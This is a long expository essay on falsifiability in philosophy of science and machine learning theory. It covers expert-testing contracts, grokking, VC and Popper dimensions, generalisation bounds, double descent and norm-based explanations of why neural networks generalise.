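Someone who is paid to supply theories may have a motive to make them up. In *Falsifiability* (2008), the economists Wojciech Olszewski and Alvaro Sandroni study whether a client could protect herself by insisting on falsifiable theories. In their simplest example, Alice will draw one ball from an urn and wants to know how likely each colour is. Bob offers to tell her, but she doesn't know whether he has seen inside the urn, so she requires him to name at least one colour as impossible. She pays him for a theory that meets this condition and fines him more than the payment if she draws a colour he said was impossible.

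Suppose there are ten colours, the payment is worth 1 to Bob and the fine costs him 8. If he knows nothing about the urn and settles on green, he could lose 7 overall, because all the balls might be green. But if he picks the colour at random, the chance that it turns up is one in ten whatever the urn contains, so he gains 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 on average. Bob would therefore accept the contract even if he judged every option by the worst possible urn.

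Olszewski and Sandroni prove that more data need not expose him, even if Alice can test forever and make the fine as large as she likes. They call a theory falsifiable if, whatever has happened so far, it rules out some later sequence of events.

If Bob has to predict an endless series of coin tosses, he can forbid one randomly chosen sequence for the first 10 tosses, another for the next 11, another for the next 12 and so on. The chance that the forbidden sequence occurs is 1/1,024 for the first group and 1/2,048 for the second, and it keeps halving with each later group. These chances add up to 1/512, so Bob's theory has at least a 99.8 percent chance of surviving forever, however the coin behaves. If Alice raises the fine, he can start with longer sequences.

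Bob's theory forbids very little, but requiring him to forbid more, as a defender of the preference rule might suggest, would not always help Alice tell whether he is an expert. In the urn example, she could require him to call five of the ten colours impossible. An honest expert who knows that all ten are equally common would then be refuted half the time, so he would accept only if the fine were no more than twice the payment. An ignorant Bob who picked five colours at random would also be refuted half the time, so he would accept the same terms.

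Alice can keep ignorant experts away if she is willing to lose some informed ones. With ten colours and a fine of 12, Bob can no longer protect himself by guessing, but an expert would still accept if he knew that the urn contained no green balls, or if he could investigate until he found a colour he could safely exclude. Alice could also draw many times, putting the ball back each time, and require a theory to exclude a colour on every draw. If Bob guessed at random, he would have only about a 0.5 percent chance of surviving fifty draws. Demanding more content works here because Alice penalises failure and the informed expert can rule something out.

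Rewarding successful predictions wouldn't solve Alice's problem. Olszewski and Sandroni show, under some technical assumptions, that if informed experts always accept a contract of this kind, an ignorant expert can profitably accept it too. But they find one contract based on penalties that separates informed experts from ignorant ones, and they describe it with Popper's example of white swans.

Suppose Alice pays Bob 0.05 for any theory. She then picks a number of swans so large that, according to his theory, there is at most a 1 percent chance that the first non-white swan will appear only after that many white ones. If that happens, she fines him 1. If Bob is informed, his expected fine is at most 0.01, so he expects to gain at least 0.04. If he is ignorant, he can choose a theory at random, but however he randomizes, there is some number of white swans after which a non-white one would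 almost certainly get him fined. He therefore refuses the deal if he judges it by its worst case.

This contract does not depend on strict falsification, since the event that triggers the fine can be improbable rather than impossible under the theory. It also works only if Bob is very cautious. An ignorant expert who thought a non-white swan was unlikely to appear so late would probably take the money.

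### Prime numbers and grokking

Researchers who study neural networks can end up with arbitrary explanations without intending to deceive, because many quantities change while a network trains and some will happen to track its performance. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) deliberately construct an absurd explanation of grokking. Grokking occurs when a network learns early on to label all its training data correctly but performs badly on test data, and then, after a long period without apparent improvement, its test performance rises sharply.

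Jeffares and van der Schaar rounded a network's weights to whole numbers at different points in training and counted how many were prime. Averaged over ten runs, the count closely tracked the rise in test accuracy. A similar count also tracked double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as networks get larger. One could speculate that hidden arithmetic symmetries in the data make training favour prime weights.

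Weight growth explains why prime weights and test accuracy increase together in the grokking experiment. Most of the weights start close to zero, and neither 0 nor 1 is prime. As training continues, the weights grow and more of them round to 2, 3, 5 and other primes, while test accuracy also rises. Jeffares and van der Schaar add that an explanation based on the size of the weights might not offer much broader insight either.

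They call the prime-number account a narrow ad hoc hypothesis, fitted so closely to one phenomenon that it gives no reliable guidance about anything else. They contrast this with broad explanatory theories about general matters, such as how optimisation works or how performance changes with a model's size. They draw on Popper's criticism of hypotheses that restore agreement with the facts but have no falsifiable consequences of their own.

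The prime-number account does not quite fit Popper's description because we can read it in two ways. It is true as a summary of two experiments, but then it rules out no further results. If we read it as a claim that prime weights determine test performance in all networks, it rules out a great deal and would be easy to refute. In many networks, we can double the weights leading into a unit and halve those leading out of it without changing the network's outputs. This would change the number of prime weights but not test performance. Before anyone had tried this, the preference rule would have favoured the claim about all networks over the same claim about one, even though the broader claim was no less arbitrary.

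Jeffares and van der Schaar also doubt that explaining grokking is valuable in itself. In 2025 they reported that it typically appears on small algorithmic tasks and weakens as the dataset grows, and that attempts to find it in realistic settings had failed. Researchers had produced it with other kinds of data, but they did so by starting training with greatly enlarged weights. The sudden jump in performance also depends partly on the measure used, because accuracy can leap while the loss, the error that training directly reduces, changes less dramatically.

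They still think grokking is useful for testing broader ideas. If a network seems to stop improving and then suddenly improves, researchers may need better measures of what it is learning in the meantime. One proposal is that such a network first fits the data with roughly the internal features it started with, and only later learns features suited to the task. The proposal concerns how networks learn in general, so researchers can test it where no grokking occurs. Through work on grokking, researchers also found a numerical instability in softmax, a standard function that turns a network's scores into probabilities, and developed a more stable replacement.

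### Content or usefulness

Jeffares and van der Schaar want theories to be falsifiable and to make predictions beyond the setting in which they were devised, which is close to Popper's demand for universality. They also say that a revised theory should fit the evidence better without becoming less falsifiable. These parts of their standard concern a theory's content rather than its usefulness.

But Jeffares and van der Schaar also discuss an explanation with as much content as possible. If we know a network's weights and its input, we can calculate every intermediate value and the final output. If we also know the right answer, we can calculate how the next training step will change each weight. These calculations rule out every result except the one that occurs. They still consider this a weak explanation for many purposes, because it does not teach us general principles that we could use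 to build better systems.

They state that two explanations can be equally accurate but differ in practical value. They therefore argue that scientists should use falsifiability and evidence to evaluate theories, and expected usefulness to decide which ones to pursue. This standard excludes arbitrary additions more reliably than content does, because nobody expects claims about prime weights or square orbits to have a practical use.

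One objection is that nobody can know in advance which theories will prove useful. One reply is that a noisy estimate is still better than a random one, and that funding bodies and individual researchers make such estimates all the time. This is reasonable, but it makes the choice depend heavily on the researcher's judgement of which ideas are likely to work elsewhere. The preference rule was supposed to let researchers choose by comparing what the theories forbid, without such a judgement.

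The lottery ticket hypothesis shows that a hypothesis can be useful even if it is very hard to falsify. It holds that any large network with random starting weights contains a much smaller network that, trained on its own, would match the accuracy of the whole in no more training steps. To refute it for a given network, we would have to show that none of the smaller networks inside it can do this, and even a network with 300 weights contains more of them than there are atoms in the observable universe.

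Researchers found such "winning tickets" by training the full network, removing the less important weights, resetting the rest to their starting values and training again. The claim that this procedure always works is bolder and much easier to refute, and the procedure turned out to be very sensitive to the training settings. The main hope was to identify the tickets before training, but nobody had found a practical way to do so. The idea still influenced work on making networks smaller and reducing the computation they need. In 2023 Jonathan Frankle, who first proposed the hypothesis, said he no longer thought people should work on lottery tickets as a research area, though he believed there was still much to learn from the original paper about how to do science.

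## Falsifiability as a guide for the learner itself

People proposed all the hypotheses discussed so far, but a learning method also has to choose a hypothesis. A program that learns to sort mangoes into good and bad might do better on new mangoes if it followed Popper's rule of favouring hypotheses that forbid more.

The rule does not rank individual functions. Suppose one function divides the mangoes with a straight line and another winds around every exception in the tasted batch. Each gives every mango exactly one label and forbids the other label, so the winding function forbids just as much as the straight one, even though it looks more complicated. Any mango on which the two disagree refutes one and not the other, so neither function's potential falsifiers include all of the other's. They also tie on dimension, because one mango is enough to refute either.

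Classes of functions do differ in what they rule out. We can read a class as the claim that one of its functions labels every mango correctly. A set of labelled mangoes refutes this claim if no function in the class fits them all. A few mangoes can refute the claim for the class of straight-line boundaries, but if the boundary can have any shape, nothing refutes it except a pair of mangoes with the same colour and softness but different labels. So under the preference rule, the learner should choose from the class that can fit fewer patterns.

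### Points that a line can separate

Learning theorists often use the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, to measure how many patterns a class of functions can fit. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling them, some function in the class gives those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

We can label three mangoes that form a triangle on the graph of colour against softness as good or bad in eight ways. If all three have the same label, we can draw the line off to one side. Otherwise one mango differs from the other two, and a line can cut off its corner of the triangle. Straight lines therefore shatter these three points.

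Straight lines cannot shatter any set of four mangoes. If the mangoes lie at the corners of a square, with good ones at the ends of one diagonal and bad ones at the ends of the other, no straight line separates good from bad. If one mango lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line separates it from them. The VC dimension of straight lines in the plane is therefore three. With three measurements per object, the boundary is a flat plane and the VC dimension is four. Each further measurement adds one.

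Lines exclude a much larger share of the labellings as the number of points grows. They can produce at most 14 of the 16 labellings of four points and 92 of the 1,024 labellings of ten. For 1,000 points, they can produce just under a million of the 2^1000 possible labellings.

### Popper's dimension for the same class

Popper's dimension of a theory is the largest number of observations that can never refute it, whatever they are. It resembles the VC dimension, but Corfield and colleagues show that the two differ for straight lines. Two distinct points can never refute the claim that a straight line separates good points from bad ones, but three can if they lie in a row and only the middle one is bad. Popper's dimension is therefore two, while the VC dimension is three.

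The two numbers differ because the VC dimension depends on the arrangement of points that the class fits most easily, while Popper's dimension depends on the arrangement that most easily refutes the class. A class has a VC dimension of at least three if it can fit every labelling of at least one set of three points, but it has a Popper dimension of at least three only if it can fit every labelling of every set of three points.

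The gap between Popper's dimension and the VC dimension grows with the number of measurements. Corfield and colleagues imagine someone who claims that a flat plane can separate women from men by weight, height and waist size. Suppose we find a woman who measures 60 kg, 160 cm and 80 cm, a man who measures 70 kg, 170 cm and 90 cm, and another woman who measures 80 kg, 180 cm and 100 cm. The man lies exactly halfway between the women, so these three people refute the claim. Three people can refute it in the same way however many measurements we use. With 1,000 measurements, Popper's dimension is still two, but the VC dimension is 1,001.

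The measures also disagree about universality. For Popper, a law that covers more objects is more falsifiable. But extending the domain of a class of functions can never lower its VC dimension and may raise it, because there are more points among which to find a set that the class shatters. (Corfield and colleagues add that the disagreement is less clear-cut for VC entropy, a subtler measure that depends on where the data come from.)

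### A class with one parameter that can fit anything

Popper usually inferred a curve's dimension from its number of free parameters, which can be misleading. For example, suppose each object has a single positive measurement x, and we call the object good if sin(bx) is positive and bad if negative. We can adjust only b, which sets how fast the sine wave oscillates.

We can produce any labelling of three objects placed at 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. To find b, we start with 1, add 10 if the object at 0.1 should be bad, add 100 if the one at 0.01 should be bad and 1,000 if the one at 0.001 should be bad, and multiply the total by π. If only the object at 0.01 should be bad, b is 101π. The values of bx are then 10.1π, 1.01π and 0.101π, and their sines are positive, negative and positive, as required. The same method works if we add objects at 0.0001, 0.00001 and so on, so the class has an infinite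 VC dimension although it has only one parameter.

Some classes also have many parameters and a low VC dimension. Corfield and colleagues mention support vector machines, which look for a boundary that leaves a wide margin on either side.

They also overstate slightly when they say that the sine class can fit every labelling of any finite set of distinct points. If the objects are at 1, 2, 3 and 4, no value of b makes the first two good, the third bad and the fourth good. The first three labels require b to lie between π/3 and π/2 (apart from multiples of 2π), which makes sin(4b) negative. Four well-chosen observations can therefore refute the sine class, so its Popper dimension is at most three. This makes it at least as falsifiable by Popper's measure as he took the circle hypothesis to be, even though it is as unfalsifiable as a class can be by the other measure.

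### Whether Popper made a mistake

Corfield and colleagues consider whether Popper simply got his definition wrong. A defender could say he had imprecise measurements in mind, since nobody can observe that three points lie exactly on a line. The two dimensions would then agree for flat boundaries, but Popper's figure of five for ellipses would still be wrong. If one of four recorded positions lies well inside the triangle formed by the others, no ellipse passes near all four, so the dimension is only three even allowing for ordinary measurement error. Popper also didn't consider how many points it takes to refute the sine waves he called simple.

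Their more charitable reading is that Popper was describing a different activity. The VC dimension belongs to a theory of passive learning, in which the learner receives random examples from a fixed source and tries to do well on further examples from it. Popper's scientist looks for counterexamples. An active tester who had measured one woman and one man would search for another woman whose measurements continue the line through the first two people, whereas someone who measures whoever walks in may never meet her. Universality also makes more sense on this reading, because a wider domain gives the tester more places to look.

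Corfield and colleagues do not fully adopt either reading. They find no evidence that Popper saw the need for such a generous interpretation, but they also think it wrong to treat him as having merely half-discovered VC theory.

In a follow-up paper, *On the relations and differences between Popper dimension, exclusion dimension and VC-dimension*, Yevgeny Seldin and Bernhard Schölkopf (2013) look for a better match to Popper's concepts in learning by membership queries, where the learner picks a point and asks for its label. They derive relations between Popper's dimension, the VC dimension and the exclusion dimension, which comes from that field. They say that even the field's concepts are still distant from Popper's.

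A network trained on a fixed set of photographs cannot obtain new ones, so the passive theory is the one to examine if falsifiability is to guide such a learner. That theory also has the advantage of including proven results about performance on new data.

### What a restrictive class guarantees

The proof is short if the class H contains a finite number |H| of functions. Suppose we draw n labelled examples at random from the same source that will supply the new ones. A function's training error is the share of these examples that it gets wrong, and its true error is the probability that it gets a new example wrong.

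If we pick a function before seeing the examples, its training error and true error are usually close, for the same reason that the share of heads in many tosses of a fair coin is usually close to a half. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the true error exceeds the training error by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²).

A learning method, though, picks its function *after* seeing the examples, so it may pick one that fits them by luck. A function that labels mangoes no better than a coin toss has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten in a row right. In a class of 1,024 such functions, we should expect about one to do so. To be safe, we add up the chances of a misleading result for all the functions in the class, which gives at most |H|e^(−2nε²). If we set this equal to δ, the risk of failure that we are willing to accept, and solve for ε, we get

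ε = √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

With probability at least 1 − δ, no function in the class has a true error more than ε above its training error. The table gives ε for 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05.

| Number of functions in the class | Bound on the gap between true and training error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 |
| 2^10 | 0.07 |
| 2^100 | 0.19 |
| 2^1000 | 0.59 |

A class of 2^1000 functions can be large enough to give 1,000 examples every possible labelling. A perfect fit is then no evidence for a function, and the bound guarantees only that a function with no training errors has a true error of at most 0.59, which is worse than tossing a coin. We would need about 70,000 examples to bring the bound for this class back down to 0.07.

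There are infinitely many straight lines, so the formula does not apply to them directly. Sterkenburg (2024), *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, gives a similar bound that replaces ln|H| with a constant times the VC dimension. If the VC dimension is infinite, as it is for the sine class, no learning method can guarantee that, with enough examples, it will come close to the best function in the class whatever the source is like.

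Balduzzi's *Falsifiable =⇒ Learnable* expresses such results in terms of falsifiability. For a given set of n points, one of his measures is 1 − (log₂ N)/n, where N is the number of labellings the class can produce. Straight lines can produce about 2^20 labellings of 1,000 points, so they score 0.98. A class that can produce every labelling scores 0. Balduzzi proves that as this score approaches 1, the best learning method's expected error on new data approaches that of the best function in the class.

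This is probably the best support that learning theory offers for Popper's rule. But it requires far more than forbidding most possible outcomes. A class that rules out 999 of every 1,000 labellings of 1,000 points still scores only 0.01, because an enormous number of labellings remain.

### A small gap and a large error

A function can have a small gap and still make many errors. Suppose a class contains only one function, which calls every mango good. Its gap is very probably below 0.04, the smallest bound in the table. But if half of all mangoes are bad, the function will be wrong about half the time, both in training and afterwards. Balduzzi points out that a maximally falsifiable class has a perfect guarantee of this sort no matter how badly it explains the data.

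Learning theorists therefore divide the error of the chosen function into two parts. The approximation error is the true error of the best function in the class. The estimation error is how much worse the chosen function is than the best one. Restricting the class makes the estimation error easier to control, but it can increase the approximation error, because it may remove every good function.

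This trade-off can make the less falsifiable class the better choice. Suppose the best function in a class of 2^10 gets 30 percent of 1,000 examples wrong, while the best in a class of 2^100 gets 5 percent wrong. With the gaps from the table, the guaranteed maximum is 0.37 for the small class and 0.24 for the large one. (Splitting the 5 percent risk between the two classes, as we should if we compare them on the same data, does not change these figures to two decimals.)

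Vapnik's method of structural risk minimisation automates the comparison. Engineers first fix a sequence of function classes, such as curves of degree one, two and three. The method then picks the function with the lowest sum of training error and a penalty that rises with the VC dimension of its class. If two classes fit equally well, it chooses from the more restrictive one, much as Popper's rule favours the more falsifiable theory when other things are equal. But comparing their fit requires training data, whereas Popper's rule was supposed to apply before any test.

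### Restriction as a means to an end

Sterkenburg thinks these results justify a preference for simple classes, within limits. He imagines someone who knows something about a problem and must express it as a class of functions. She wants a method that will probably come close to the best function in her class, whatever the source of the data. She can have this only if the class has a finite VC dimension, and the lower the dimension, the stronger the guarantee. So she should express her knowledge in as restrictive a class as she can.

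According to this argument, the learner should restrict her class of functions in order to get a good guarantee, which is always relative to the class she has chosen. Her prior knowledge also limits how far she can restrict the class. Without this limit, the advice would always be to pick a class with a single function, and she would have nothing left to learn.

The no-free-lunch theorems of learning theory show that any fully specified learning method, including its class, does badly on some sources where another method does well, so this reasoning cannot show that restrictive classes do better on every problem. Sterkenburg accepts this but thinks it is still useful to know how to proceed from what we already believe, even if we cannot justify those beliefs from nothing.

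The argument also doesn't favour simple functions over complicated ones, because the finite-class bound depends on the number of functions and not on their form. Sterkenburg cites the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who observed in 1978 that an arbitrary class with the same number of functions would give identical results. If we replaced 1,024 tidy curves with 1,024 scribbles chosen before seeing the data, the bound on the gap would still be 0.07. The scribbles would almost certainly fit badly, but that wouldn't change the bound. A hypothesis can forbid a great deal for no good reason, as with square orbits for comets.

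The guarantee also has limits. It assumes that new examples come from the same source as the training data, which may be false for a program trained on one orchard's mangoes and used on another's. It also applies to the method before anyone draws the sample. With a δ of 0.05, at most one sample in twenty will break the bound, but we cannot tell from the bound whether ours does. And because the bound has to hold for every source, even the most difficult, it is often much too loose for ordinary ones.

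### Training as a series of refutations

In *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks*, Buchholz and Raidl (2022) look for falsification in the training process instead. They consider the VC dimension unhelpful for neural networks because networks with very high capacity often generalise well. They also object that it measures a whole class of hypotheses, whereas they read Popper as comparing single hypotheses.

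They draw on Lakatos's refinement of Popper's view, in which scientists reject a theory only once they have a better one. In their account, a network's current weights are the current hypothesis, and each step of gradient descent proposes a rival. If the rival has a lower average error on the training data, it replaces the current hypothesis. The network's architecture, the layout of its units and connections, corresponds to background knowledge because engineers don't change it during training.

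Popper also required scientists to find a reproducible effect before treating a theory as refuted, and Buchholz and Raidl think that the average error supplies one. A single mislabelled photograph has little influence on an average over thousands. They also note that gradient descent tends to end at settings with small weights, even when this isn't explicitly required. They interpret this as a preference, like Popper's, for simple hypotheses.

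They acknowledge that a network goes through the same photographs repeatedly and does not design experiments or collect new evidence. They suggest that learning methods might become more robust if they received a continuous stream of new data chosen to be difficult for them. This is close to the active testing that Corfield and colleagues attribute to Popper.

The comparison is weakest on how the network rejects hypotheses. Gradient descent, as engineers usually run it, adopts new weights after each small batch without checking whether they do better on the rest of the training data. As a result, the average error over all the data sometimes rises, which means a worse hypothesis has replaced a better one.

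The parallel about simplicity has a different problem. Functions with small weights and functions with large weights both give each photograph one label, so they forbid equally much. Even if gradient descent always favored small weights, it would not be favoring more falsifiable functions. Popper wanted scientists to test bold hypotheses, but Buchholz and Raidl themselves say it is unclear how to assess the boldness of a setting of weights.

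They could reply by grouping functions by the size of their weights. All functions whose weights stay below a certain limit form a class, and lowering the limit never enlarges the class and usually shrinks it. A preference for small weights would then be a preference for functions from more restrictive classes. But someone still has to explain why we should group functions by the size of their weights and not by some other quantity.

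### Why no ordering suits every kind of data

Batterman and Woodward argue that only facts about the data can provide such an explanation. They reject the idea that hypotheses can be ranked in a fixed order by how likely they are to generalise, for any kind of data. Their examples of such orderings include Popper's ordering by falsifiability and the preferences for linear functions over quadratic ones and for fewer free parameters. They also include measures of capacity based on shattering, when people interpret each measure as such an ordering.

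In their view, a preference works when it matches the structure of the data. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness, except at the edges of objects. They think photographs therefore suit smooth functions, in which small changes in the input rarely cause large changes in the output. Tables of unrelated measurements have no such structure, so preferring smooth functions may do harm there.

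A small example supports their conclusion. A street climbs a hill, with houses numbered 1 to 8, odd numbers on one side and even numbers on the other. One class contains the 16 labellings, out of 256 possible, that change at most once as we go up the street. We get a second class by reversing the labels of the even-numbered houses in each of those 16. Its labellings mostly alternate from one number to the next.

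The two classes forbid the same number of labellings. Both have a VC dimension of two and a Popper dimension of two, and Popper's subclass relation does not rank them. But if we want to predict which houses a flood would reach, the first class is right, because the water rises to a certain height and stops. If houses 1 and 2 flood while 7 and 8 stay dry, no labelling in the alternating class fits. If we want to predict which front doors face south, the alternating class is right, and houses 1, 2 and 3 are enough to refute the first class. A learner could not work out which class to use for which question from how much each one forbids.

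This does not contradict the finite-class bound, which holds for every source. If the two classes contain equally many functions, they have the same bound on the gap between training error and error on new data, for both floods and front doors. Falsifiability, suitably measured, orders classes the same way in every domain, but it orders them by how well we can trust the training error. Batterman and Woodward are concerned with the error on new data, which also depends on whether the class contains a good function.

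A Popperian might object that Popper only advised scientists to try the more falsifiable hypothesis first, and never promised that it would generalise. Batterman and Woodward recognise that someone can treat linear hypotheses as the best first choice and still expect them to fail sometimes. But a kind of hypothesis that is a good first choice for learning about floods can be a bad one for learning about front doors. A learner that has only a few labelled houses and cannot ask for more may have to predict from the first hypothesis it finds that fits them.

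### Whether a preference is only another restriction

Batterman and Woodward report a referee's objection that if training favours smooth functions, we can treat this as a restriction on the class of functions the network can effectively use. The network's success would then be due to a restrictive class after all, and we could explain it without mentioning the data.

They concede that such a redescription is sometimes possible but deny that it makes the data irrelevant. Any preference for smooth functions stays the same when researchers replace the true labels with random ones, yet the network generalises only from the true labels. The difference in generalisation must come from the data, whether or not we call the preference a restriction.

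Some relevant features of the data are also hard to describe as restrictions on the class. For example, most photographs of cats and dogs are unambiguous. A collection with many unclear pictures would be harder to learn from, even if the network could use the same functions.

Another difficulty for the objection is that a preference for smooth functions does not rule out functions that fit random labels, since training can still reach them. A class that includes everything training can reach is therefore too large for the classical bound to be useful.

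A better version of the objection uses a sequence of classes, as structural risk minimisation does. We could order functions by smoothness before training and let the guarantee depend on how far down the order the network has to go to fit the data. The network might find a smooth function for the true labels but only a very rough one for the random labels. The guarantee would then be strong for the true labels and weak for the random ones, even with the same network and ordering. This answers the point about random labels quite well and gives restriction a real role in the explanation.

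But it does not restore an ordering that works in every domain. The guarantee is strong for photographs only because they happen to be data that a smooth function can fit. In the street example, allowing only labellings that change at most once restricts the learner as much as allowing only those that mostly alternate, so the amount of restriction cannot explain why only one of the two restrictions predicts floods.

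The claim that a network generalises because its effective class is restrictive is also testable only if we define that class in advance. If we define it as whatever functions training finds when it succeeds, the claim fits every success and rules nothing out. With a definition set in advance, such as a limit on the size of the weights, researchers can check whether trained networks stay within the limit and whether other functions within the limit that fit the training data also do well on new data.

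## Explanations that name a measurable quantity

Many explanations of why neural networks generalise do set such a limit in advance. According to these explanations, networks generalise when a particular quantity, such as the number of weights or their overall size, is low. These are theories about learners, so Popper's rule now applies to a researcher's choice of theory rather than to the function a network learns. The theories seem well suited to the rule because anyone can compute the quantity for a trained network and compare it with the network's errors on new data.

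### Theorems and explanations

Most of these explanations grew out of generalisation bounds, theorems that limit how far the true error can exceed the training error. One of them, the finite-class bound, is useless for large networks. Zhang and colleagues trained a network with 1,649,402 weights. If each weight is stored as 32 bits, the network can represent at most 2^52,780,864 functions. With 50,000 training images and a 5 percent chance that the bound fails, it limits the gap between true and training error to 19.1, or 1,910 percentage points.

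The gap between a model's training and test accuracy cannot exceed 100 percentage points, so a bound of 100 points or more is compatible with every possible test result. Learning theorists call such a bound vacuous, and in Popper's terms it has no empirical content.

Even a tight bound doesn't rule out any result by itself. If a theorem limits a network's error to 30 percent and the network gets only 5 percent of new images wrong, the result is consistent with the theorem. If the network gets 40 percent wrong, people will blame an unlucky sample or a false auxiliary assumption rather than a mistake in the proof. The assumption they will most likely blame is that the new images come from the same source as the training images.

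Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio (2017), in *Generalization in Deep Learning*, point out that these theorems give sufficient conditions for a small gap, such as the class having low capacity. The theorems don't show that these conditions are necessary, so a network with enormous capacity can generalise well without contradicting any of them. Learning theory does contain results in the other direction, but they concern the worst possible source of data, which may be very different from photographs of cats and trucks.

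They prove similarly that linear models do not need small weights to generalise, though small weights may be sufficient. For example, a model might predict the price of a flat from its floor area, which someone has entered twice by mistake. Weights of 1 and 0 on the two entries give exactly the same predictions as weights of 1,001 and −1,000, including for flats the model was not trained on.

An explanation goes beyond the theorem by claiming that real networks generalise *because* the quantity is small. Researchers could refute this claim by finding networks that generalise although the quantity is large, or by changing the quantity and finding that the errors stay the same.

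A guarantee can also be tight without explaining anything. Kawaguchi and colleagues consider an engineer who uses 10,000 held-out images to choose among a trillion candidate networks. With a probability of at least 0.9, the chosen network's true error exceeds its error on those images by less than 7 percentage points, whatever its capacity or the size of its weights. But the engineer learns only that the network works, and *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) calls such a bound "essentially silent" when viewed as a theory.

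### What the explanations forbid

The table states the main explanations of this kind and gives a finding that would contradict each.

| Quantity | Explanation | Finding that would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity, often approximated by the number of weights | Networks generalise when they have few weights for the amount of training data | Of two networks that fit the same data, the one with more weights makes fewer errors on new images |
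| Norm, a measure of the overall size of the weights | Networks generalise when training keeps the weights small | The weights grow while errors on new images become rarer |
| Margin, the lead of the correct category's score over the next highest score | Networks generalise when they classify the training images by a wide margin | Networks with narrower margins make fewer errors on new images |
| Flatness, how little the training error rises when the weights change slightly | Networks generalise when training ends at a flat solution | A flat solution does badly, or a sharp one does well |
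| Description length, how briefly someone can describe the trained network | Networks generalise when they have learned something that a short description captures | Networks with equally long descriptions have very different error rates on new images |

Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, offer a longer list of tests. They want a theory's predicted error to change in the right way with the difficulty of the data, the size of the training set, the architecture and the optimisation algorithm. The prediction should also be close to the true error, or at least below 100 percent. Researchers should be able to compute it efficiently and prove that it holds.

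The first five requirements add empirical content. For example, a theory that meets the first must predict more errors on CIFAR10 than on MNIST, an easier set of handwritten digits, and even more errors when the labels are corrupted. The requirement of efficient computation is about whether we can test the theory in practice. A proof gives us confidence in a bound but doesn't add to the results it rules out.

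A researcher can state any of these explanations in a stronger or weaker form. "The network with the smaller norm always has the smaller gap" entails "the network with the smaller norm usually has the smaller gap", so the preference rule ranks the first higher. The rule does not rank the norm explanation against the flatness explanation, because a pair of networks could contradict either one and agree with the other.

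### Larger networks that do better

According to a bold version of the capacity explanation, once a network is large enough to fit its training data, adding weights makes it generalise worse. In separate 2019 papers, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues and Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues contradicted this by describing double descent, in which test error falls as networks grow, rises to a peak near the size at which a network can only just fit its training data, and then falls again.

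Polynomials illustrate why this might happen. With exactly as many coefficients as data points, only one curve passes through all the points, and it must bend to follow every measurement error. With more coefficients, infinitely many curves pass through the points, and the fitting procedure may produce a smoother one.

The peak also counts against the equally simple claim that larger networks always do better. Valle-Pérez and Louis conclude more modestly that performance depends only weakly on the number of weights once a network is large enough, and they expect any good theory to reproduce this.

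The success of large networks does not contradict classical learning theory, which never implied that they would do badly. But their number of weights cannot explain why they succeed.

### Weights that grow with the data

Theorists responded by deriving bounds that depend on the size of the weights instead of their number. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) tested these bounds in a way few people had tried. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST with different amounts of data, stopping each run once the network correctly classified 99 percent of the training images by a fixed margin.

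The test error fell roughly in proportion to the training set size raised to the power of −0.43, so with ten times as much data the network made about 37 percent as many errors. The weights ended up farther from their starting values when the network had seen more data. The bounds grew at least as fast as the training set size to the power of 0.68, which makes them almost five times as large with ten times as much data. They behaved better when training used larger batches.

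The bounds remained true because they were far above the actual error throughout. But an explanation that ties generalisation to these norms rules out what Nagarajan and Kolter observed. The older bounds based on counting weights were also vacuous, but at least they shrank as the training set grew.

Dziugaite and colleagues explain how a norm can predict generalisation without causing it. A support vector machine finds the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side, which is equivalent to finding the boundary with the widest margin. Small weights therefore indicate that the data allow a wide margin and that the classifier is likely to do well. But only the sign of the score determines the label, so doubling all the weights after training doubles the norm without changing any predictions.

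Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, provide more recent evidence for the same conclusion. (This is not the Zhang who worked on the random-label experiment.) They examine the path norm, which many researchers consider the best norm for modern networks. To compute the path norm, we multiply the weights along each path from the input to the output and combine the products into one number. Doubling the weights that lead into a unit and halving those that lead out leaves the path norm unchanged, as it should.

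Zhang and Louis trained the same large network on pictures of clothing with two optimisers, both variants of gradient descent. With the first, the path norm started at about 100,000 for small training sets and fell steadily as they grew. With the second, it was near 0.1 and did not consistently rise or fall. When they reduced the second optimiser's learning rate, which sets the size of each step, the path norm started between 100,000 and a million, then fell by a factor of about 10,000. The test error was nearly the same in all three cases.

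Zhang and Louis accept that a good measure should respond to a change of optimiser that alters what the network predicts, because such a change can affect generalisation. They object that the path norm can also change greatly when the predictions and test error stay nearly the same. For some networks, they prove that two training schedules produce the same function at every step, while the weights under one schedule become vastly larger.

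### The smallest possible class

These norms fail, but some other description of what gradient descent favours might do better. Nagarajan and Kolter tried to settle this for all bounds that rely on uniform convergence, which means that no function in the class has a misleading training error. The finite-class proof relies on it, as do almost all the bounds in this area.

The smallest usable class contains only the functions that training picks for typical samples of the data. If the bound is vacuous even for that class, a better measure of capacity will not help. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed cases where this happens.

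In the simplest case, each example has a few informative measurements and an enormous number that are pure noise. A linear classifier trained by gradient descent gives a typical training example a score of about 36 for the correct label. The informative measurements contribute 4 and the noise contributes 32, because the classifier has memorised the noise in that example. A new example has different noise, which contributes almost nothing, so it scores about 4 and the classifier still labels it correctly.

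Now suppose we reverse the sign of all the noise in the training examples. The informative measurements still contribute 4, but the noise contributes −32, so the score is −28 and the classifier gets every one of these examples wrong.

The reversed sample is as probable as the original, because the noise is as likely to be positive as negative. Uniform convergence lets us ignore a small share of possible samples, but they must be the same samples for every function. Each function fails on a different reversed sample, so we cannot ignore all of these samples. The bound on the gap is therefore close to 1, although the classifier makes almost no errors on new examples.

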